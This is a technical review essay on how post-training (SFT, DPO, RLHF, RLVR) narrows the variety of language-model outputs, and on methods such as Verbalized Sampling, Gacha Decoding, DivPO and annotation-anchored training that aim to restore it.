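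Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity. When they made the Think models answer immediately, accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on harder geometry problems, but diversity did not recover except for small gains on a couple of tasks. The narrowing therefore came from what the models had learned rather than from the format of their answers.

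These results come from one family of models at one size. Every model used the same temperature, so the figures don't show how the stages would compare if each model ran at its own best setting. The measurements cover variety only in final answers, not in the reasoning. SFT also always came first, when there was the most diversity to lose. The study gives good evidence that SFT on the answers of two teachers can remove most of a model's variety, but it doesn't show how the losses from SFT, DPO and RL would compare under equal conditions.

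### When base models overtake trained ones

Mean embedding distance is a poor way to detect rare answers. If a model uses an approach in 1% of its attempts, that approach appears in only about 2% of pairs and hardly affects the mean, but it may be the only one that works on a hard problem. Researchers who study reasoning therefore often compare models by pass@k at large k.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with RLVR to their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR, as currently practised, doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns and that the trained models stay within the limits of their base models.

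A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.54. With nine attempts per problem, however, the base model is slightly ahead, at 0.61 against 0.60, and with 50 attempts it leads 0.99 to 0.60.

The main objection to such results is that many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. A faulty method that reaches the right number 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Some of the base model's advantage at large k may therefore be luck.

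Others dispute the conclusion itself. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, by Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), cites work in which much longer reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve, and other work that traces the outcome to the choice of training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. These claims are compatible with the crossover that Yue and colleagues observed, since they concern different training runs, but they count against treating the base model as a fixed ceiling. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts that RLVR is useful but points out that its advantage shrinks or vanishes when the base model gets the same number of samples.

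#### The sharpening tax

Oh and colleagues studied the same question on tasks where luck should matter less. The models had to use software tools over several turns, for example to find and buy a product in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with the post-trained versions from the same developers, and gave each model up to 128 attempts per task.

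Post-training made Google's Gemma 4 31B more predictable on WebShop, in both success and failure. The share of tasks it solved on every attempt rose from zero to 26%, but the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44%. After about three attempts per task, the base model overtook the post-trained model in the share of tasks solved at least once. For the version with 4 billion parameters, the base model had not overtaken the post-trained model by 128 attempts.

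To put the change into one number, Oh and colleagues first measure how much a model gains from retries, up to a budget of K attempts:

S(K) = Σ [pass@K − pass@k] / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The sharpening tax is the base model's S(K) minus the trained model's. In the ten-problem example with K = 50, S is about 0.20 for the base model and 0.003 for the trained one, so the tax is 0.19. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

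A positive tax doesn't always mean the model has lost anything. If training had produced a model that solved each of the ten problems in 90% of its attempts, the tax would still be 0.17, because retries would rarely be needed. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this second source of the tax, and the pass@k curves are better evidence of lost coverage than the count of 36.

The test conditions also differed. The base models were given a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool commands. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard setup, because the extra help made them perform worse, and they ran with their explicit reasoning mode switched off. Comparing these released pairs cannot show which training stage caused the loss, because the developers have not fully disclosed how they trained the models.

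In a separate experiment in the same paper, Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and trained it with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Over five runs, pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5% on average, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. GRPO produced a similar fall, and so did both methods on a second game. This is more direct evidence than the Olmo 3 results that reinforcement learning reduces diversity, though it comes from narrow training on single games.

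The researchers avoided part of the loss by raising the sampling temperature during training for puzzles the model kept failing and lowering it for easy ones. With this change, PPO reached a pass@128 of 69.7% and a higher pass@1.

### Similarity between companies' models

*Artificial Hivemind* reported similarity between different companies' models, but its evidence comes from finished models, so the similarity can't be traced to a training stage. It could have several causes. The companies pretrain on much of the same web text, and their raters may have similar tastes. They also train on one another's outputs. For example, Olmo 3, built by an American non-profit institute, learned from the answers of OpenAI's GPT models in one lineage and from those of two Chinese models in another.

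*What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), which compares 27 language models with web search, has the same limitation. It found that search results contained 18.7% more diversity than the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5, so GPT-5 was 15.7% less diverse than search. A September 2026 press release from the University of Copenhagen, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge*, instead described GPT-5, the most varied model, as at least 18.7% less varied than Google.

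Wright and colleagues sent each model 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that implied one another. They then calculated the effective number of different claims per topic, adjusting for how completely each sample covered what the model might say. The average was 2,621 for GPT-5 and 3,110 for web search, though the search figure is probably an underestimate because it came from at most 40 web pages per topic.

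In the same data, newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Letting a model consult search results added about 660 effective claims to an average of 940. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues tentatively attribute this to larger models memorising more. However, the score counts false claims as well as true ones, so smaller models may score higher because they make a wider range of mistakes.

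All 27 systems had been through instruction tuning, so the gap with search can't be attributed to a particular training stage. Some of the gap may not come from training, since 40 web pages have many authors and each model's answers come from a single system. The upward trend is equally hard to explain, because developers changed their pretraining data, model sizes and tuning methods together. Separating these causes would require testing each model's base version on the same 155 topics, and OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-5.

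## Why preference ratings concentrate a model on typical answers

The Olmo 3 results show that tuning on preference pairs can remove much of the variety left after supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show why. Part of the reason is that training can exaggerate raters' preferences. When raters disagree, it can turn a small majority into near-certainty. Raters also seem to lean towards the more conventional of two answers that are about equally good, and training magnifies that preference too.

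### How a small majority takes over

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces this split when A's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, because 60/40 is 1.5. At the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty, an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the odds of A are therefore

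π*(A) / π*(B) = exp(ln 1.5 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, as often as the raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to DPO. The table shows A's share for other majorities.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
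| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Without any penalty, the model would always give the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority were only 51%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this extreme outcome "preference collapse", in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper adds that β may also correct the scale of an imperfect reward model. However, a β below 1 would help with this only if the learned reward gaps were too small, and overfitting tends to make them too large.

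Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem, because the optimum is still biased toward answers that are likely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, while 60% of raters prefer B. The optimum weights each answer by its reference probability times the share of raters who prefer it, which is 0.9 × 0.4 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 for B, so A still gets 86%. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same general family leaves this bias in place.

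They also looked for it in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small models from Meta. For random pairs of answers, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They tentatively attribute this imbalance to length, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If so, the finding is weaker evidence of mode collapse than it seems, because any particular long answer is improbable, but the many possible long answers can together make up a large share of what the model writes.

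Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), whose average is the entropy of the model's answers. The optimum then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), regardless of its probability under the reference model. Even meaningless strings receive some probability, and a Llama model tuned this way sometimes failed to write natural sentences. The final version restricts the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. At β = 1, it matched the reward model's pairwise preferences more closely, reducing the average KL divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. But the Llama model's answers were less varied as measured by entropy, which was 0.79 compared with 1.05 under ordinary RLHF.

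Whether a model should match its raters' proportions is also debatable. A 60/40 split can mean that 60% of people always want A and the rest always want B, or that everyone is nearly indifferent, and the Bradley–Terry score is the same in both cases. If people are divided and each gets one answer, always giving A pleases 60% of them, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% pleases only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Matching makes more sense when the model is simulating a population or suggesting several options to one person.

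### One reward model for several groups

A reward model usually learns from the pooled comparisons of all raters. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the best fit to such data is an average over groups:

p(A preferred to B) = Σ η_u · p_u(A preferred to B)

where η_u is group u's share of the comparisons. If four fifths of the comparisons come from a group that prefers A 90% of the time, and the rest from a group that prefers A 10% of the time, the pooled figure is 74%. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, B's share at the optimum is then below 0.01%, although one group in the data strongly prefers it.

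Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far a model trained on a single reward falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and did not care about sentiment. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short, even though short positive reviews would have satisfied both groups.

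Their alternative estimates a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group it serves worst. This protects groups but doesn't directly protect variety, because a model that always gave the same short, positive review could still score very well.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Majority amplification does not explain why raters have a preference in the first place. Zhang and colleagues propose one reason, typicality bias, meaning that people favour familiar and predictable text even when it is no better. They draw on older findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality.

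To put this into the reward, they use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives

exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) · π_ref^(α/β) · exp(ε/β)

The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. The RLHF optimum multiplies what remains by π_ref, which leaves

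π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor differs. If α is zero, the model keeps the reference model's proportions. If α is positive, the answers that were already most common become more common and the rest become less so, much as they would at a lower sampling temperature. The bias acts as a tie-breaker, so it should matter most for jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers.

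Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the reference model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher rating, which raises an even chance to about 59%.

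This is good evidence that more typical answers tend to get higher ratings, but it does not fully isolate the bias. The answers in each pair were equally correct, but the more probable one may have been clearer or better organised, which is a sound reason to prefer it.

According to the formula, even a modest bias can have a large effect. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Suppose the reference model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising these to the power 6.7 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002.

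These figures illustrate the formula and are not a prediction. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer has L tokens, the average is the total divided by L, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βL). For ten-token jokes the exponent is 1.57, and the three shares are 59%, 27% and 14%. For 100-token answers it is 1.06, and the shares are almost the same as before preference training. How strongly typicality bias narrows a real model therefore depends on how the reward model scores long answers, which the HelpSteer test does not measure.

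Biased comparisons also can't explain narrowing that happens before preference tuning begins. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on poems, Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the drop happened during SFT.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a similar pattern. The researchers asked models to sample from stated distributions, such as a 70/30 split, and measured the error by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. For OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers say they used supervised tuning and no RLHF.

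### Verbalized Sampling

If a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, users can get variety by choosing a prompt whose most typical response is itself varied. For example, a model that repeats the same coffee joke whenever it is asked for one can still give five different jokes when asked for a list. Zhang and colleagues built on their analysis to develop a prompting method that uses this idea, called Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. Sending a five-answer prompt six times produces 30 answers. One variant asks the model to reason first, and another asks for more answers over several turns of a conversation. The prompt can also require answers with probabilities below a threshold, and lowering the threshold increases variety.

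Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities matters because it pushes the response towards the distribution the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, ordinary prompting kept producing California and Texas. Under Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities the model stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

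The main experiments used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The table shows diversity as mean embedding distance, in per cent, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling with reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

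Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting. The plain list achieved 59% of this gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes, so much of the gain does not depend on the probabilities. When people rated how much pairs of answers differed, on a scale from 1 to 4, the methods came out in the same order. For jokes, the averages were 1.83 for ordinary prompting, 2.93 for the list and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling.

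Questions with many short correct answers gave a similar result. Over 100 answers per question, ordinary prompting produced 10% of the correct answers, a plain list 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. The probabilities seemed to help more in a test on training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method and fine-tuned smaller models on the results. Average accuracy was 30.6% with problems from ordinary prompting, 34.3% with those from lists and 36.1% with those from Verbalized Sampling. It was 32.8% without fine-tuning, so training on the repetitive problems from ordinary prompting lowered accuracy.

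The result most relevant to mode collapse comes from Tülu 3. After DPO, its poems had 23.8% of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompting and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling. These percentages compare diversity scores, so they do not show that Verbalized Sampling recovered two thirds of the base model's ideas. A model could produce equally varied poems from different ideas.

The method uses more tokens than asking for a single answer, and it works better with more capable models. The gains in diversity were 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. The basic form of the method also reduced writing quality somewhat, and the reduction was larger for the smaller models.

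### Do the probabilities add anything?

Researchers who tried Verbalized Sampling in 2026 mostly agree that asking a model for several answers at once increases variety, but they disagree about whether asking for probabilities works better than a well-written request for a list.

The clearest support comes from simulated surveys. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions with known results from US polls. The usual method gives the model a persona, asks for that person's answer and repeats this for many personas. The researchers ran some persona-question pairs 50 times each, and for 57% of those pairs the model gave the same answer every time. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. When the researchers asked once for the whole distribution of responses, the distance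 fell to 0.22, and Verbalized Sampling did about equally well. In a survey, the stated probabilities are themselves the answer, so this result applies only partly to stories or jokes.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, used the multi-turn version to write varied test cases. Generating all the cases in a single step made them less diverse, and the difference was largest for the most capable models, consistent with the trend Zhang and colleagues found. The comparison changed both the number of turns and the request for probabilities, so it cannot separate their effects.

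Other results are less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the valid answers to simple questions within 50 attempts when the prompt asked for all the answers. Adding a request for probabilities reduced this to 84.3%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached only 68.6%. For a small Llama model, adding the request for probabilities raised coverage by about one point. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) found no gain even over ordinary prompting when GPT-5-mini wrote stories. The mean embedding distance was 0.25 with Verbalized Sampling and 0.28 without it, a difference well within the reported spread of either score.

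In the broadest comparison, *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that simply asking for a list often beat every earlier method they tried, including Verbalized Sampling. They suggest that their result differs from the original Verbalized Sampling result because they tuned the number of answers per list and drew up to 512 answers per prompt, while earlier studies drew about 8 to 32. Someone who needs only a few answers may therefore see a different ranking.

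### Randomness from outside the model

Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, stops relying on the language model to make random choices. It works as follows:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting, main character and point of view.
2. For the first decision, it lists several distinct options, and a random number generator picks one, each with equal probability.
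3. It does the same for each later decision, with the earlier choices in view, so that a story set in ancient Rome might get options such as gladiators or a plot in the Senate.
4. It proposes several complete plans based on these choices, and the generator picks one.
5. It writes the answer to fit the plan.

Five options at each of six decisions give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible paths, far more than a model could usefully put in one list.

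The evaluation counted only answers whose quality was above 95% of the average for ordinary prompting. On open-ended chat requests with 256 answers each, Gacha Decoding gave Claude Opus 4.8 a Vendi Score 7.1 times that of ordinary prompting. About 55 of its answers covered as many effective modes as 256 answers from lists, and about 12 covered as many as 256 from Verbalized Sampling. Each answer requires a lot of planning text, so the saving in computation is smaller than the reduction in answers.

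The gains persisted when the researchers made the model choose its most probable token at every step, which left the generator as the only source of randomness. The gains were also larger for more capable models, even where ordinary prompting produced less varied answers. A model that can follow instructions well evidently has many more answers available than it gives by default. Gacha Decoding gives every listed option the same chance, so it suits users who want to cover many possibilities but would poorly imitate the base model's distribution or a population's opinions. It also can't choose an option that the model never lists.

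### What prompting can recover

These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". But they only tried suppressing the Think models' reasoning. They did not change the request or test Verbalized Sampling, so their evidence does not support such a broad conclusion.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. The probabilities a model gives to its answers depend on the prompt, so a better prompt can avoid the collapse without repairing it. An ordinary prompt still gets the typical answer.

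There is also some evidence that prompting alone doesn't recover all of the variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers in tuned models with the corresponding layers from before post-training. In three model families, the restored models gave more varied correct answers than the fully tuned ones, even when both received the same Verbalized Sampling prompt.

How much diversity is permanently lost probably also depends on the model. The Tülu 3 result comes from a model with 70 billion parameters, while the Olmo 3 models in the study had 7 billion. Verbalized Sampling helps weaker models less. Researchers could test this directly by running these prompts on every Olmo 3 checkpoint and counting how many of the base model's correct strategies reappear.

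## Choosing and labelling training examples to keep variety

Changing how a tuned model answers an ordinary prompt takes more training. Developers can change the examples the model learns from while keeping the training algorithm and the reward the same, with no added bonus for diversity.

### Pairing unusual good answers with common poor ones

To build preference pairs for DPO, developers often sample several answers to a prompt and pair the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. If the best answer is also the one the model gives most often, training makes it more common still. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change only how the pair is chosen. Their method, DivPO, has five steps:

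1. The model writes a pool of answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model scores each answer.
3. A threshold ρ, a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores, defines two groups. Answers within ρ of the top score are good, and answers within ρ of the bottom score are poor.
4. A diversity measure picks the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most common poor answer as the rejected one.
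5. DPO trains on this pair with its usual loss.

Suppose the model writes six jokes about coffee, and "unusual" means having a low probability under the model.

| Joke | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 |
| B | 9 | 0.10 |
| C | 8 | 0.02 |
| D | 6 | 0.01 |
| E | 2 | 0.15 |
| F | 0 | 0.03 |

With ρ at 30%, jokes scoring 7 or more are good and jokes scoring 3 or less are poor. DivPO picks C as the preferred answer and E as the rejected one, while ordinary selection would pick A, already the most common joke, as preferred and F as rejected. D is the rarest joke, but its middling score keeps it out of both groups. With ρ at 50%, D would count as good and replace C as the preferred answer, so a higher threshold increases variety but lowers quality somewhat. With ρ at zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

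A single extreme score can distort this rule's results. If F had scored −30, the range would be 40 points and every other joke would count as good. *Diverse, not Short* (2025), which reimplements DivPO for comparison, avoids this problem by ranking the pool and taking the top and bottom quarters.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and more than 10% of the model's people were called Astrid. Every correctly formatted answer had the same reward, so the training pairs ranked rare people above common ones, with some extra pairs to teach the format. Over 10,000 outputs, the number of different values, as a share of valid answers, averaged 24% for the starting model. It fell to 8.5% after DPO with fresh answers sampled during training and rose to 54.1% after DivPO trained the same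 way. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between the last two figures in percentage points, and the second figure is more than six times the first.

The other task had no single correct answer. The model listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title, and the researchers counted the different words across 16 lists.

| Training | Different words | Win rate against starting model |
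|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | n/a |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

At 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and its average reward was only 6.4% lower. The drop in quality looks larger when measured by win rate. The same reward model selected the training pairs and judged the outputs, so these figures don't show whether people would agree with its judgments.

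The 74.6% applies to word lists. When the starting model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, the stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than the stories from DPO's. Some of the DivPO stories printed in the paper contain oddities such as "Chimarera", which raise the count of distinct words as much as a new idea does.

### Giving unusual answers more weight

DivPO discards most of the answers in each pool. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all their pairs and change how much each one counts. They measure an answer's deviation, which is its mean embedding distance from the other answers to the same prompt, and multiply the usual loss by it:

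loss for a pair = δ_w · (DPO loss for that pair)

Here δ_w is the deviation of the preferred answer, rescaled so that the lowest value for a prompt is 0 and the average is 1. If four answers have deviations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, their weights are 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. A pair whose preferred answer is the most typical of the four has no effect on training. The distance can reflect meaning, style or both.

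The training data were about 421,000 stories posted on r/WritingPrompts, and readers' votes determined which story in a pair was preferred. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. The two stories for such a prompt are equally far from each other, so each gets a weight of 1 and the method is the same as ordinary DPO. The remaining prompts supplied most of the stories.

When tuned with both kinds of deviation, Llama 3.1 8B came close to the human stories in diversity of meaning and scored only slightly below GPT-4o for quality. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% increase in diversity with a 5% drop in quality. The quality scores came from a model trained to predict readers' votes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the actual votes.

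Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time. Much of that advantage came from training on human stories, since plain DPO on the same data also produced more variety than GPT-4o. The judges rated the new model's set more diverse than plain DPO's in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. They also chose which set had the best single story, and the new model's results were not significantly different from DPO's. That question favours a varied set, which has more chances to include one very good story.

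Chung and colleagues compared weighting directly with DivPO and found that weighting gave more diversity, while DivPO usually scored slightly higher on quality. Weighting worked less well when each prompt had at most four stories, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to DPO's level but lost some of the added diversity.

Neither method corrects the ratings, so typicality bias can still affect which answers count as good. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became more uniform in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplified preferences hidden in the reward. Stories can therefore become more varied in vocabulary or embedding distance and still have similar arcs and openings.

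### Labelling what a text is about

Preference pairs come late in training, when supervised fine-tuning may already have removed much of the variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start in pretraining. They divide writing an answer into choosing its content, z, and putting that content into words:

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

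Supervised fine-tuning should change Q, so that the model writes helpful, well-formed answers. But it also replaces R, the broad range of content learned in pretraining, with the narrower range in the fine-tuning data. Annotation-anchored training aims to learn the new Q while keeping the R from pretraining.

To separate the two, the researchers write the content out as text. Another language model writes short tags for each passage of the pretraining documents, covering features such as topic, location, people, actions and mood. The tags go in front of the passage, so the model being trained learns to predict suitable tags from the preceding text and then write a passage that fits them.

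For SFT, the same annotator tags every example answer. Each training sequence contains the prompt, the tags and the answer, in that order. The loss is computed only on the answer, except in 0.3% of examples, where it also includes a few tag names to keep the format stable. This trains the model to write answers that fit given tags, but not to learn which tags are common in the new data. The choice of tags could still drift somewhat, because the same weights produce both the tags and the answers.

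When a user asks for a story, the model first samples tags, such as Baghdad for the location and Mir Hussein for a character, and then writes a story to match. The user sees only the story. Gacha Decoding also chooses the content before the wording, but it gives every option an equal chance, while this method samples options in roughly the proportions learned in pretraining.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other features, and the table shows the average entropy of those labels.

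| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The largest annotated model avoided about 85% of the diversity loss caused by ordinary SFT, and the two smaller ones avoided 73% and 56%. At every size, average accuracy on nine standard tests stayed within 1.4 points of the ordinary model's. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the tags were omitted at sampling time.

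The main drawback is that the tags have to be included from pretraining onward. When the researchers added them only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, well short of 7.67. Tagging the corpus took about three days on a machine with eight GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model, though the same tags can be reused for models of any size. The method is also untested on models anywhere near the size of current chatbots.

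### Models that are too varied

Springer and colleagues also found that ordinary SFT on more examples reduced variety further. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report that more examples bring variety to the right level. The results are compatible because SFT teaches a model the spread of its training data. Springer's team used data narrower than the base model's output, while Skobelev's team used samples from the population they wanted the model to imitate.

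Skobelev and colleagues measure spread by collision probability, C, the chance that two independent answers match. They divide the model's C by the target's to get a ratio, R. An R of 2 means that the model has half as many effective answers as the target. An R below 1 means that the model is over-dispersed, or more varied than the target. For example, if people choose between two options 90/10 and the model chooses 50/50, the target's C is 0.82, the model's is 0.50, and R is 0.61.

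For a target p and a model q, they prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

SFT reduces the forward divergence on the right. If it falls to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. With too little data, the model can end up either too narrow or too varied. A model trained on ten tosses of a fair coin, seven of them heads, may learn a 70/30 split, which is narrower than the true 50/50. A model that starts with its probability spread too evenly may stay too varied.

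#### Surveys

The survey experiment used the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. The researchers gave four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters a description of a demographic group and a multiple-choice question, then compared the models' probabilities with the answers of at least 60 real members of that group. Before fine-tuning, three models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had ratios close to 1.

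With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, each a single respondent's answer to one question, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Very small training sets could make the ratio worse. On the General Social Survey, they raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio from 0.99 to as high as 2.22, and larger sets brought it back near 1.

A model can match the spread of people's answers and still give the wrong ones. If 70% of people say yes and the model says no 70% of the time, R is exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured total variation distance, which fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11 after training on all the data. The ratios also stayed close to 1, at 1.01 to 1.05, when measured against respondents left out of training. But those respondents had answered the same questions the models trained on, so this doesn't show that the calibration carries over to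 new questions.

#### Code

The code experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest problems and people's solutions to them. The same four models wrote 32 Python programs for each problem. Exact matches between whole programs are too rare to count, so the researchers used a similarity score based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's parsed structure into another's. The table shows the median ratio before and after fine-tuning on accepted human solutions, for problems that could be scored both times.

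| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Outputs that parsed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43%, 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14%, 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99%, 92% |

Both Qwen models started out too varied and moved towards the human level. But most of their initial outputs were not valid Python, and the ratio excludes those. The models' programs also only had to parse, whereas the human solutions had passed the contest's checks, so some of the excess variety may have been errors. The evidence for excess variety in code is therefore weaker than the evidence for narrowness in the surveys.

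### Where the target answers come from

In surveys, programming contests and writing forums, many people answer the same question, but most chatbot requests have no such collection of answers. A model can still learn a realistic spread from many similar prompts with one answer each. However, 3,000 examples are unlikely to be enough for stories or advice, which have far more possible answers than a multiple-choice question. Matching the spread of human answers may also be the wrong goal, for example when a programmer wants equal coverage of the possible solutions.

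Developers often use other models' answers as training examples, and the student then learns to match the distribution of its teachers' answers. If two teachers each tell the same coffee joke 90% of the time, a student trained on their answers will learn to do so too, however many examples it sees. If each teacher always repeats one joke but the two jokes differ, the student can learn both. Olmo 3's Think models lost much of their variety after SFT on two teachers' answers, which fits this account, but that study did not vary the number of teachers.

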